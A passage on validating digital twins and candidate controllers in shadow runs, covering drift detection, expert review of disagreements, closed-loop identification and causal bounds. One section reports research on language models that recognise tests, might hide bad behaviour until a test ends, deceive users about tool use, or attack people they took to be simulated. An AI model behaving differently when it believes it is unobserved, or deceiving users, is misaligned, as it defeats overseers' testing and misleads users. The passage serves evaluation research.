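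Averages also need breaking down by condition. *MIRAGE* (2026) compared two users' average data rates in a real wireless network and its twin. The twin's rate was 1.45% too high for the user with a clear line of sight to the antenna and 36.5% too low for the user without one. Even the close match for the first user is weak evidence that the twin is accurate. The test sent each user data at 50 megabits per second, and the first user received nearly all of it in both the network and the twin, so their maximum speeds could still be very different.

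Keane and colleagues divide their results by manoeuvre and then by aircraft type. Finer divisions leave fewer cases in each group. When Kwong and colleagues checked the Toronto model by postal area, they could not calculate its sensitivity for one area. If a twin meets every tolerance and the team examines 40 groups at the 5% level, about two will seem to fail by chance. A failure in a group not named in the plan is therefore only a reason to collect more data.

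### Drift and the edge of the operating domain

A twin that passes in March may fail in June because an airline changes its procedures or a sensor slowly loses accuracy. Engineers call such changes drift. Testing for drift after every reading, by checking whether the error has risen, makes false alarms more likely. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations without any drift, an ordinary statistical test raised an alarm in 4.8% of cases when run once, after 5,000 readings, and in 51% when run after every reading.

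Their own detector accumulates evidence instead. It starts at 1 and multiplies its total after each reading by

exp(δz − δ²/2)

where z is the number of standard deviations by which the error exceeds its normal level, and δ is the size of the shift the detector is looking for. With δ = 1, an error at the normal level multiplies the total by 0.61, and an error two standard deviations above it multiplies the total by 4.5. The detector averages the results for several values of δ and raises an alarm when the total reaches 1,000. As long as nothing has changed, the expected total never exceeds 1, so the chance of ever reaching 1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000, however often anyone looks. A shift of half a standard deviation took about 69 readings to detect, and a shift of three took two or three.

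This guarantee holds only if a high error doesn't make the next one more likely to be high. Errors in successive readings of an aircraft's position don't meet this condition, but giving the detector one error per encounter reduces the problem.

An alarm shows that the twin and the real system have diverged, but not why, so the team has to repeat the comparison layer by layer. After an alarm, Zhang and colleagues' software infers the network's settings again and restarts the simulator. During a shadow run, the team can allow this without restarting the count only if the rules on frozen versions permit it.

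Error-based detectors are always late, because nobody can score a 10-minute forecast until 10 minutes have passed. For the Stanford kidney model the delay was a year, so Morse and colleagues tried three checks that need no outcomes. They compared the average of each input in the archive and in the live data, and 66 of 75 differed significantly. They compared the distributions of the model's risk scores, which also differed. Finally, they trained a second model to tell from a patient's data whether the record came from the archive or the live feed. Its AUC was 0.71, compared with the roughly 0.5 expected if the two sets were alike.

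The data for all three checks were available on 1 October 2019, a year before anyone could measure the model's accuracy. However, these checks detect any difference, even a harmless one, and Morse and colleagues could not say how large a difference should trigger a review. The checks are most useful as an early reason to look more closely.

The continuous check of the operating domain gives the earliest warning because it comes before the twin makes a forecast. Keane and colleagues want the warning to reach the AI agents too, so that they don't rely on the twin's predictions. The team should keep scoring forecasts made outside the domain, report them separately and state what share of the run they make up. It should classify each forecast using only the conditions at its start. If the team could reclassify a forecast after seeing a large error, almost any twin would look accurate inside its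 domain.

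## Judging decisions that were never carried out

A twin can pass all these checks before the candidate has made any decisions, so the candidate needs its own score. The real record can't provide that score after the fork point, because it contains only what followed the incumbent's action.

### What the shadow log records

Bista gives a short routine for validating a candidate controller for a communications network in shadow mode. For each event in the existing controller's log, the routine gives the candidate the logged observation and passes the candidate's proposed action to a safety checker, which returns a verdict and a reason. It then stores the time, the existing controller's action, the candidate's proposal, the verdict, the reason, and the network's performance after the existing controller's action.

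Suppose the incumbent controller sends 70% of urgent traffic over a reliable link and the rest over a cheap one, while the candidate proposes an even split. The checker marks the proposal safe, and the log records a delay of 5 ms beside it. The 70/30 split caused that delay. An analyst who averages the delays over all the proposals marked safe has therefore measured the incumbent's performance.

The log can show how often the candidate would have broken a rule the checker covers, in which conditions, and how far its proposals were from the incumbent's actions. It can't show how much delay the even split would have caused. It also can't show how the candidate would perform once its own actions had affected the network, because every observation comes from a network that the incumbent was running. The checker's result is a prediction, which later measurements can test only if the incumbent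 happens to take the same action. The routine doesn't measure how long the candidate takes to respond, so a team using it in a live run has to add that measurement.

Many candidates have a safety filter that corrects their proposals, and Bista recommends logging the action both before and after the correction. In one example, a program proposes to divide 100 blocks of radio capacity 15/75/10 between three classes of traffic. The filter changes this to 30/60/10 because the most urgent class already has delays of 7.8 ms, above its limit of 6 ms. If the incumbent also chose 30/60/10, the candidate agreed with it only because of the filter, and would have given the urgent traffic too little capacity if the filter had failed.

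Bista advises continuing the shadow run until the predicted difference in risk between the two controllers is stable across traffic patterns, link failures and users' movements. The candidate's predicted risk must also be lower than the other controller's, or only slightly higher, because the difference would also be stable if the candidate's risk were higher by the same large amount every week.

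### Why agreement is a poor score

The agreement rate is the share of moments at which the candidate and the incumbent choose the same action. It is easy to calculate but also easy to misread, because a useless candidate can score almost as high as one that recognises when to act. Suppose an air traffic controller decides at 10,000 moments whether to give an instruction, and orders a turn at 100 of them. A candidate that never gives an instruction agrees with the controller 99% of the time. A candidate that recognises all 100 situations but orders a descent instead of a turn in 60 of them agrees 99.4% of the time.

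Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

Here, pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if both sides chose at random with their usual frequencies. Kappa is 0 for the candidate that does nothing and about 0.70 for the other.

Scoring by kappa still assumes that the incumbent's choice was right. The 60 descents lower the score even if each was as safe as the turn, and repeating a controller's mistake raises it. If the candidate gives the same instruction as the controller but 20 seconds later, a moment-by-moment comparison also counts two disagreements, one at each instruction. Comparing whole episodes, such as each encounter between two converging aircraft, avoids this.

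### Sorting the disagreements

Experts need to sort disagreements between the candidate and the incumbent into four groups: candidate better, incumbent better, both acceptable, and cannot tell. Without the "both acceptable" group, reviewers would have to pick a winner when neither decision is better, and differences of style would count as errors. The "cannot tell" group is for cases that depend on unrecorded information or on how events would have unfolded under the candidate's decision.

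Each disagreement also needs a severity rating. The rating should reflect the worst plausible consequence of either decision rather than what happened, because only the incumbent's decision was carried out.

Suppose a run produces 1,000 disagreements, of which 40 are severe. The reviewers judge all 40 but only a random 96 of the 960 minor ones, and the team multiplies the counts from that sample by ten to estimate the totals for all 960.

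| Verdict | Minor cases (estimated) | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate better | 480 | 6 |
| Incumbent better | 240 | 14 |
| Both acceptable | 200 | 12 |
| Cannot tell | 40 | 8 |

By simple count, the candidate did better in 486 cases and the incumbent in 254. If a severe case counts as much as 50 minor ones, the incumbent leads 940 to 780, and it leads at any weight above 30. At a weight of 50, the "cannot tell" cases are worth another 440 points, enough to put the candidate ahead if all were decided in its favor. The comparison is therefore unresolved, which leaving those cases out would hide. However many minor cases the candidate wins, the 14 severe cases in which it did worse must also stay within the plan's limit on dangerous decisions.

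### Who should judge

The reviewers should be people who do the incumbent's job but were not on duty at the time, so that they don't judge their own decisions. The candidate's developers shouldn't be reviewers either. Two reviewers should rate each case independently, and a third should settle disagreements. The team should report how often the first two disagreed. If they disagreed in 30% of cases, a lead of a few points for the candidate or the incumbent is weak evidence that its decisions were better.

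Reviewers should not know which decision was the AI controller's. They should see the situation as it was at the time, with both decisions in the same format and in random order. They also shouldn't see the outcome, because it would reveal which decision was carried out, and knowing that a risky decision went well makes it look sounder than it was.

Small differences in style can still reveal which decisions came from the software. For example, human controllers may assign headings in steps of five degrees while the software assigns 247, so the team can round the software's figure if this doesn't change its effect. The team can then ask reviewers to guess the source of each decision, as researchers did in the trial with cardiologists. If the reviewers guess correctly much more often than chance, their verdicts may partly reflect their opinions of machines.

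The sample should include some cases in which the candidate and the incumbent agreed, because both may have been wrong and a review limited to disagreements would miss those errors.

### Running the candidate onward from the fork

The twin can help with cases that reviewers can't settle. At the fork point, software copies the current state into the twin and starts two branches. One simulates the incumbent's recorded commands. The other simulates the candidate's decision, feeds the result back to the candidate and lets it go on deciding. The team compares the two branches, because comparing the candidate's branch with the real record would mix the quality of the candidate's decisions with the twin's errors. The branches should run long enough for the consequences to appear, but no longer than the look-ahead time at which the twin passed its own test.

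Other people in the scene are harder to account for, because their recorded behaviour was a response to the incumbent. Suppose a driver brakes and the car behind slows down. If the candidate would not have braked, the car behind would have had no reason to slow, but it still does in the recording.

Self-driving car researchers have addressed this problem under the name silent testing. Wang (2021), in *Silent Testing for Safety Validation of Automated Driving in Field Operation*, develops a method in which a human or an older automated system drives the real car. A virtual car runs alongside it in a simulated world, using the real car's sensor data but with no connection to its steering or brakes. Once the two cars are in different places, the data no longer match what the virtual car would sense. If the virtual car has fallen 8 metres behind, an obstacle 30 metres ahead of the real car should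 be 38 metres ahead of the virtual one. Wang corrects for this by converting the coordinates, but that can't add a pedestrian who would have been visible from the virtual car's position if a parked lorry hid them from the real car's sensors.

Wang's method has two settings, how long each virtual car runs and how often a new one starts. Shorter runs keep the virtual car closer to the real one but leave less time for a bad decision to have consequences. A criticality index identifies dangerous moments, and a ring buffer, which continually overwrites its oldest data, keeps a record of what led up to them. *Online Safety Assessment of Automated Vehicles Using Silent Testing* (Wang, Storms and Winner, 2022) extends the approach to assessing safety while the car is driving.

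*Bridging the Gap between Open Loop Tests and Statistical Validation* (Koenig, Gutbrod and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that infers what the surrounding drivers intend, starts a simulation from the real scene, and simulates how those drivers would respond to the automated car. The result depends on the driver model as well as on the candidate controller, and a shadow run can't check how real drivers would have reacted to a manoeuvre that never took place.

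Tesla's shadow mode had an easier task than supporting a safety claim, which requires knowing how the network's own decisions would have turned out. Its main purpose was to collect cases for retraining, and a case can be worth training on without that knowledge.

### How small errors compound

When the candidate's own actions determine what it sees next, small errors can build up. Suppose a driving system steers half a degree too far left. On recorded video, the error stays at half a degree because a human kept the car in the middle of the lane. If the system steers the car itself at 20 metres per second, the car drifts 17 centimetres to the left every second. After five seconds it has moved almost 90 centimetres, enough to take a typical car over the lane marking, and the camera shows a view that may not appear in the training data.

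A simple model shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the candidate makes a mistake with probability ε at each step as long as the situation is familiar. In a recording of T steps, the expected number of mistakes is εT. In a loop, the worst case is that a mistake leads into unfamiliar situations in which every later decision is also wrong. A mistake at step t then costs all the remaining steps, and the expected total is about

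εT²/2

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the expected number of mistakes is 0.1 in a recorded test and up to about 5, or 50 times as many, when the candidate controls the system. If the candidate returns to familiar situations five steps after a mistake, that second number falls to about 0.5. The team can't tell from the score on recorded situations which kind of candidate it has, because a mistake in a recorded test doesn't affect the situations that follow.

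This helps explain why the self-driving system whose planned path was closest to the human driver's came second to last when it had to drive. Running a candidate controller in a closed-loop simulation shows whether it can recover from errors, but the result then depends on the simulator.

### When simulated and real tests disagree

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured this dependence with a small model car in a room with a printed track. They tested a system that steers directly from camera images and a modular one that locates obstacles with a depth sensor, and ran both in four ways. The fully real test and the full simulation were the extremes. In a third test, the real car drove while the software received simulated sensor data, and in a fourth, software inserted virtual obstacles into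 the real car's sensor data (mixed reality). On an easy course, neither system ever failed. The other courses gave these failures:

| Test | Camera system, hard course | Modular system, hard course | Camera system, new room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real car and sensors | 0 of 5 | 4 of 8 | 3 of 3 |
| Full simulation | 5 of 5 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 3 |
| Real car, simulated sensors | 5 of 5 | 2 of 8 | Not run |
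| Mixed reality | 0 of 5 | 4 of 8 | 3 of 3 |

The same simulator rejected a system that worked and passed one that crashed or left the track in half its real runs. The samples are small. If the modular system's real and simulated failure rates were equal, a split as uneven as 4 failures in 8 real runs and none in 8 simulated runs would still occur about 8% of the time. For the camera system on the hard course, the equivalent figure is under 1%, so chance is a much less likely explanation.

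The simulated car travelled 30% too far at a given throttle. Putting the real car in the loop almost eliminated this error, but the camera system still failed every run with simulated images. When the researchers gave the modular system the exact positions of the obstacles, it completed all eight runs both in reality and in simulation, so its failures in reality came from perception.

A shadow run has an advantage over full simulation because it uses real sensor data up to the fork point. After the fork, a candidate that works from camera images needs pictures from places where no camera was, which brings back the risk of a wrong verdict. The risk is lower for a candidate that works from positions, such as aircraft tracks.

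*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies and distinguishes "false confidence", when simulation misses real failures, from "false alarms", when it reports failures that don't occur in reality. Nearly all the studies reported some measurement or validation, but only 61 combined different kinds of measure, such as sensor accuracy and driving behaviour. Even those don't establish which inaccuracies change a test's verdict. A team testing candidate controllers in a twin should therefore check the twin's verdicts as well as its measurements, for example by checking whether it reproduces the current controller's known failures.

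### Replaying real conversations through a new model

AI laboratories face the same problem when they test an unreleased language model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's approach. Software takes past ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cuts each one off after a user message, and has the new model write the next reply, which the user never sees. A grading model checks the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. The test ends after one reply because the user's real next message was a response to the old model. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the safety forecasts.

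Unlike most shadow tests, the replay in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) produces a forecast that the company can check after release. Across about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, the median error in the forecast rates of misbehaviour was 1.5-fold. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, the replay predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time.

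A simple baseline is to assume that rates will stay the same. For GPT-5.4, the replay beat this baseline in 8 of the 11 categories with large changes but in only 11 of all 20 categories, and it was no better overall (p = 0.66). It was least accurate for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

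To find the cause of the forecast errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. Since the model and the conversations were the same, any difference from the real rate came from the test set-up. Flaws in the set-up explained most of the largest errors. With a perfect set-up, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. A team can check a shadow run the same way by testing a second copy of an automated incumbent as if it were the candidate. If the copy's score differs from the real incumbent's, the team has to fix the test before it can interpret the candidate's score.

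Agents that use tools need simulated tools when their actions aren't carried out, and the simulation can also distort the result. OpenAI had another language model simulate the tools for about 120,000 coding sessions by its own staff. A judge model then compared a real session with a simulated one and had to pick the real one. At first it picked the simulated session only 11.6% of the time. When the simulator also had the original session, a copy of the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only network access, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

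The method can't measure behaviours that occur less than about once in 200,000 messages.

### Candidates that recognise a test

A simple control program responds to its inputs the same way whether or not its commands have any effect, but a candidate controller built on a language model may behave differently if it infers that nothing depends on its actions.

Williams and colleagues had a separate copy of GPT-5.2 classify records of the model's work as real use or a test. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of standard tests as tests, often because of exam-style questions or requests for a file with a typical test name. It labelled only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. Replaying real conversations therefore removes most of the obvious clues. However, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that inconsistent responses from simulated tools can still expose a replay, and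 that newer models are better at spotting these inconsistencies.

Anthropic reports that its model Claude Sonnet 5 mentions suspecting a test significantly more often than earlier models did. Its internal representations also appear to largely distinguish tests from real use, although the effects on behaviour have so far been modest. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 doesn't always put this awareness into words, so searching a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested gives only a minimum estimate of how often it recognises a test. According to the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), pre-deployment tests indicate that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving system are weakening.

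A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better or worse than it would in real use. In one case, OpenAI found that models that often reasoned about how they were being overseen respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Mythos 5's attacks on people it wrongly took to be simulated point the same way. However, a model could hide bad behaviour until it believed the test was over. Because the error can go in either direction, a team can't correct for it by adjusting test results by a fixed amount. Comparisons between models may be more reliable, as OpenAI found that models with higher test scores still tended to do better in real use.

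A shadow run gives the candidate another clue that it isn't in control, because its orders don't take effect. For example, it may tell an aircraft to descend, remember the order, and find the aircraft back at its old level after the next reset. The team can avoid this by starting a fresh copy without memory at each reset and showing it only the twin's branch after the fork. But a fresh copy can't show how the candidate behaves over a long shift, such as whether it becomes careless or abandons a plan. The team can test that in the twin without resets, although the twin's errors will then grow.

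If the candidate still recognises that it is in a shadow run, the results remain useful evidence of its skill. A candidate that can't keep aircraft apart when nothing depends on it is unlikely to do so when it has control. Its restraint is harder to judge. If it always asked for approval before exceeding a limit during the shadow run, but knew that the limit wasn't real, its behaviour is weak evidence that it will ask when breaking the limit would get the job done.

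## What watching alone cannot establish

After a fork point, the twin has to predict the effect of an action nobody took, but the shadow run tests its predictions only for actions the incumbent took. A longer run doesn't solve this because it mostly adds more of the incumbent's usual choices.

### Two twins that fit the same record

A water tank is enough to show the problem. Let x be the distance of the water level from its target, in centimetres. At each step, the controller moves a valve by K units for every centimetre of deviation, and the deviation becomes

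x' = (a − bK)x

Here, a is the share of the deviation that would remain after one step if the controller did nothing, and b is the change in level per unit of valve movement. In twin A, a = 1 and b = 1, so a deviation never fades by itself. In twin B, a = 0.8 and b = 0.6, so a fifth of the deviation disappears at each step without control, but moving the valve changes the level less.

The incumbent has always used K = 0.5. Twin A then gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and twin B gives 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, so both predict that the deviation halves at every step. If one of them describes the real tank exactly, both match its record perfectly. The candidate wants to react more strongly, with K = 2:

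| Step | Either twin, K = 0.5 | Twin A, K = 2 | Twin B, K = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 cm | 10 cm | 10 cm |
| 1 | 5 cm | −10 cm | −4 cm |
| 2 | 2.5 cm | 10 cm | 1.6 cm |
| 3 | 1.25 cm | −10 cm | −0.64 cm |

In twin A, the level swings 10 cm either side of the target forever, while in twin B it settles to within a centimetre of the target after three steps. Every other pair of values with a − 0.5b = 0.5 fits the record equally well. In the thermostat example, the amount of heating used revealed the wrong insulation, but here both twins reproduce the recorded valve movements as well as the levels.

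Even with random disturbances, such as rain, or longer forecasts, no score calculated from the record can reliably pick the right twin, because the record has the same statistical pattern whichever twin is right. If the team feeds the recorded valve movements to both twins and runs them for ten steps without a reset, twin A's typical error is about 3.2 times the size of a single disturbance and twin B's is about 1.7 times, because the effect of an unforeseen disturbance fades in twin B but not in twin A. These figures are the same whether the real tank behaves like A or like B, so twin B would get the better score even if it were wrong.

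### Identifying a system under feedback

Control engineers have long known this problem in system identification, the estimation of a model from a system's measured inputs and outputs. Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976), in *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop*, analysed an equation of the same form as the tank's, with random disturbances, and found the same unlimited set of equally good estimates. Knowing the controller's K doesn't help. Engineers also can't detect the problem from the data, because a more complicated system can produce exactly the same record under the same controller.

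Some common methods do worse and describe the controller instead of the system. The tank's controller always moves the valve half a unit per centimetre of deviation, so a method based only on correlation will give a deviation of 2 cm for every unit of valve movement, which is the controller's rule inverted.

Gustavsson and colleagues also show that running the controller with different settings resolves the ambiguity. If it had run for a while with K = 1, twin A would predict that each deviation disappears in one step, while twin B would predict that a fifth of it remains. Two suitably different settings are enough for a system with as many controls as measurements. A system with more controls than measurements needs more settings. For example, one with four valves and two measured levels needs at least three.

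A complex or delayed controller can also supply the missing information. If the tank's controller reacts to the previous measurement instead of the current one, the next level depends on both measurements, so software can estimate a and b separately. *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems* (2025) shows that engineers need no test signal if the controller is complex or delayed enough relative to the system, but they must know beforehand how complex the system is.

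*The informativity approach to data-driven analysis and control* (2023) gives a stricter result for linear systems without disturbances. Data alone can guarantee that a new control rule will keep the system stable only if they cover the combinations of state and action that the rule would produce. The tank's record contains only valve movements of half a unit per centimetre, so it can support that guarantee only for K = 0.5, the incumbent's rule.

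### When the incumbent knows more than the record

The tank's controller acts only on the measured level, but people often act on things that nobody records. If such a factor also affects the outcome, the result is unmeasured confounding. Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, illustrate this with a fleet of cars, some with worn brake pads. Hard braking stops a car with new pads but makes one with old pads skid. The drivers know how old their pads are and avoid braking hard if they are worn, but the data don't include the pads' age.

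Suppose 60 cars in 100 have new pads and stop in 40 metres when the driver brakes hard. The other 40 would need 70 metres, but their drivers never brake hard, so the record of hard braking contains only 40-metre stops. If a candidate controller braked hard in every car, the average stopping distance would be 52 metres. A twin that predicts 40 metres for every car matches the record perfectly, while a twin that correctly predicts the 52-metre average seems to be off by 12 metres.

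Resets make this worse in a shadow run, because each one starts the twin from a situation that the incumbent's choices led to. Among cars whose drivers have just braked gently, worn pads are more common than in the whole fleet. A twin that is right about the fleet will therefore be too optimistic about these cars' next stop, and will score worse than a twin that treats gentle braking as a sign of worn pads. But if the candidate were driving, its gentle braking would have nothing to do with the pads, and the twin that scored better would be wrong. As Cornish and colleagues point out, a twin can predict correctly when it controls the decisions and still predict badly after decisions by someone who knew more.

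### Why no record can certify a twin

Cornish and colleagues call a twin interventionally correct if, for every starting state and every sequence of actions, its outcomes have the same probabilities as the real system's would if someone carried out those actions. For example, if 10% of descents under certain conditions take longer than 12 minutes, the twin has to reproduce that rate but doesn't have to predict which descents will take longer. A team can use such a twin to compare policies, including those that choose each action in response to what has happened so far.

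Predicting how the same individual would fare under two different actions is a stronger claim than interventional correctness. Suppose half of all patients recover with a drug and half recover without it. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure everyone who would otherwise have stayed ill and prevent the rest from recovering. Even a randomised trial would give the same averages in both cases. *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework* (Laudy, 2026) proposes five levels of validation to separate the claims that data can test from those that rest on assumptions. Choosing between candidates usually requires only the averages or the probabilities of bad outcomes, so interventional correctness is enough.

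But a record can't establish even this weaker property. Cornish and colleagues prove that if there is any chance that the incumbent does something other than a given sequence of actions, even an infinitely long record doesn't determine the outcomes of that sequence without further assumptions. Suppose the incumbent ordered a descent in 30 of 100 similar situations. The record shows how those 30 descents went. In the other 70 situations, a descent might have gone well every time or badly every time, and the record would be the same. Any procedure that relies only on the record and certifies a twin that is right in one of these cases would also certify it in the other, where it is wrong.

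The result is standard in causal inference, the study of how to learn the effects of actions from data, but Cornish and colleagues say it appears to be less widely known among people who work on digital twins. Ordinary accuracy tests are still worth doing, since a twin that gets the observed cases wrong is unlikely to get the others right. *Concordance Plausibility Check for Intervention-Conditioned Human Digital Twins* (2026) therefore treats credibility on observed facts as necessary but not sufficient.

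### Bounds that can refute a twin

Cornish and colleagues propose looking for cases in which the twin must be wrong. This is possible because the record limits the true average even when it doesn't fix it. Suppose an outcome lies between 0 and 1, such as the share of a flight's delay allowance that it used up. The incumbent took the action in 30% of cases, and the outcome averaged 0.2 there. In the other 70%, the action would have led to an average somewhere between 0 and 1. The true average over all cases is therefore at least

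0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.06

and at most

0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.76

A twin that predicts an average of 0.9 for the action is wrong whatever the incumbent's hidden reasons were, but one that predicts 0.5 may be right or wrong.

| Share of cases in which the incumbent took the action | Lowest possible average | Highest possible average |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| 30% | 0.06 | 0.76 |
| 5% | 0.01 | 0.96 |
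| Never | 0 | 1 |

The width of this range, as a share of all possible values, is one minus the probability that the incumbent takes the action. The record therefore gives the strictest test where the candidate acts like the incumbent, and no test of actions the incumbent never takes.

The range widens quickly over a series of decisions. If the incumbent makes the candidate's choice 95% of the time, independently at each step, it matches the candidate on 20 choices in a row only about 36% of the time. The range then covers about 64% of the possible values.

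The econometrician Charles Manski published the basic bounds in 1990, but they let an analyst group cases only by their starting state. Cornish and colleagues extended them to groups defined by what happens along the way. For example, doctors may rarely give a high dose for four hours in a row, but do so often if a patient's blood pressure stays low. The bounds for those patients can then be much narrower. If a doctor departs from the dose sequence being evaluated, the method uses the patient's readings only up to that point and fills in the lowest and highest possible outcomes. Cornish and colleagues prove that narrowing their bounds requires more assumptions.

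The bounds hold under any amount of confounding, but a team working from a finite record still has to allow for sampling error. The method also assumes that recorded cases are independent, which successive readings usually are not, and that the real system doesn't change before the candidate takes over.

### The sepsis test

Cornish and colleagues tried the method on the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of the human body. They compared it with MIMIC-III, a collection of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. The test covered the first four hours of intensive care for 11,677 patients with sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat sepsis with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Cornish and colleagues divided the hourly dose of each into five levels, giving 25 combinations.

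Cornish and colleagues used 583 patients to choose what to test and the other 11,094 for the tests, so that no patient's data was used for both. They chose 721 combinations of a physiological quantity, a patient group, a time and a sequence of doses, covering 14 quantities in all. For each combination, they tested two hypotheses, that the simulator's average was not below the lower bound and that it was not above the upper bound. They simulated 26,115 patients to test these 1,442 hypotheses, and they limited the chance of even one false refutation to 5%.

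The tests refuted 85 hypotheses, in nine of the 14 quantities. The simulator consistently put blood chloride and skin temperature too low, and sodium and glucose too high. With Manski's original bounds, the tests refuted only 22 of 690 hypotheses. A less conservative way of calculating the sampling error raised the number of refutations from 85 to 281.

| Quantity | Hypotheses refuted | Where the simulation starts |
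|---|---|---|
| Chloride | 24 of 94 | Default value |
| Sodium | 21 of 94 | Default value |
| Potassium | 13 of 94 | Default value |
| Skin temperature | 10 of 86 | Default value |
| Systolic blood pressure | 2 of 154 | Patient's own value |
| Heart rate | 0 of 162 | Patient's own value |
| Breathing rate | 0 of 172 | Patient's own value |

The last column suggests a possible cause. Pulse lets users set a patient's initial age, sex, weight, heart rate, blood pressure and breathing rate, and fills in everything else with defaults. Of the 85 refutations, 83 concern quantities that started from a default. The simulator may have the wrong starting values for these patients rather than the wrong response to treatment. Either fault makes its predictions unreliable, but a live twin that resets to measured values might avoid the first. The zeros for heart rate and breathing rate mean that the test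 found no errors in them, which doesn't show that the simulator predicts them correctly.

Comparing the simulator directly with the record would have been misleading. In two tests of blood bicarbonate levels, the bounds refuted the simulator in the one where it came closer to the observed average. For glucose, two pairs of histograms looked almost the same, but the bounds refuted the simulator in only one of them. The results differ partly because of how often doctors chose the treatment in question, which can't be determined from the observed values alone.

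The test was also stricter for common treatments. Doctors gave no vasopressor in 86% of patient-hours, and two of the 25 dose combinations each occurred in only 0.3% of hours. If a candidate often recommended one of these rare combinations, the records could provide little evidence of what would happen, except in groups of patients for whom doctors used it more often.

### What known physics adds

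The theorem rules out certification from data alone, but engineers usually know things about the system that the data don't show. If they know that water doesn't leak from the tank, then a = 1, the record implies b = 1, and Twin B is wrong. Cornish and colleagues also accept that confounding is impossible if the recorded state and the action fully determine what happens next, which can be a reasonable assumption in low-level physics or engineering.

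For every twin that fits the tank's record, the factor at K = 2 is 2 − 3a. If engineers know only that the physical constant a lies between 0.9 and 1, the factor lies between −0.7 and −1, so the level might settle or might oscillate forever. An error of 0.1 in a causes an error of 0.3 in the forecast the team needs, but doesn't change the forecasts the team can check.

*Where the Data End and the Mechanism Begins* (Cao, 2026) studies digital twins of patients taking weight-loss drugs. Patients who lose a lot of weight and have no side effects rarely stop after six months, so the records can't show what stopping would do to them. Cao splits the twin's estimate into one part for patients whose records include the treatment choice in question and another for those whose records don't. In simulations of the first group, estimates from four twins differed by up to 0.66 percentage points of weight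 loss. A correction based on the probability of each treatment decision reduced the largest difference to 0.03 points.

For the second group, the answer depends on the physiological equations, so Cao asks how wrong they may be. The larger the allowed error, the wider the range of possible answers, and with no limit the range covers every possible outcome. The data can sometimes show that the allowed error is too small. If doctors later stop treatment in patients they would previously have kept on it, the analyst can compare the earlier predictions with what happens. In the simulations, this check rejected every time the assumption that the equations were exact. The ranges contained the true answer for every error size the check had not rejected, while an extrapolation without equations was off by 0.5 points. These are simulated patients, but a team running an airspace or plant twin could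 report its forecasts the same way, as a range for each stated error in the physics.

### Recording everything the incumbent saw

If there is no unmeasured confounding, meaning the record contains everything that influenced the incumbent's choices apart from pure chance, the team can estimate the candidate's results by reweighting the incumbent's. This method is called off-policy evaluation. Suppose the incumbent orders a turn in 80% of similar situations and a descent in 20%, and the candidate would do the reverse. Each recorded descent then gets a weight of 4 and each turn a weight of 1/4. If the incumbent descends only 1% of the time and the candidate would still descend 80% of the time, each descent gets a weight of 80, and a single unusual case can determine the estimate. Taufiq (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making*, describes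 this as a major weakness of the method when the two policies differ a lot.

A control room can record the radar picture, the radio and the telephone, which is more than most hospitals record about why a doctor made a decision. But controllers may also react to a pilot's hesitant voice or a colleague's remark across the room. Cornish and colleagues argue that hidden factors can rarely be ruled out in complicated systems. For example, if the age of the brake pads were added to the data, the weather would still be missing.

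Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an intervention*, recommend off-policy evaluation before a hospital trial, with a check on how much hidden factors could change the result. In the example where the incumbent chose the action in 30% of cases, with an average outcome of 0.2, the twin's prediction of 0.5 fell within the bounds. For that prediction to be right, the action would have had to average about 0.63 in the cases where the incumbent avoided it, three times its average where the incumbent chose it. If experts judge that hidden factors could at most double the average, the upper bound falls from 0.76 to 0.34, which rules out the twin's prediction. The conclusion then depends on the experts' judgement, which other people can see and challenge.

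### Differences between operators

Differences between human operators can substitute for an experiment. If one operator runs the tank at K = 0.5 and another at K = 1, the record distinguishes twin A from twin B. This works only if which operator is on duty is unrelated to the situation. A rota fixed weeks ahead usually meets this condition. If the supervisor gives the most experienced controller the most difficult traffic, the comparison between controllers is confounded again.

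The operators' settings also have to differ enough. Suppose the team measures the tank's factor at each setting with a standard error of 0.01. From settings of 0.5 and 1, it can predict the factor at K = 2 with a standard error of about 0.04, but from settings of 0.5 and 0.6, the standard error is about 0.2. In the second case, the team could not tell from an estimate of −1 whether the level would settle or swing more widely at every step.

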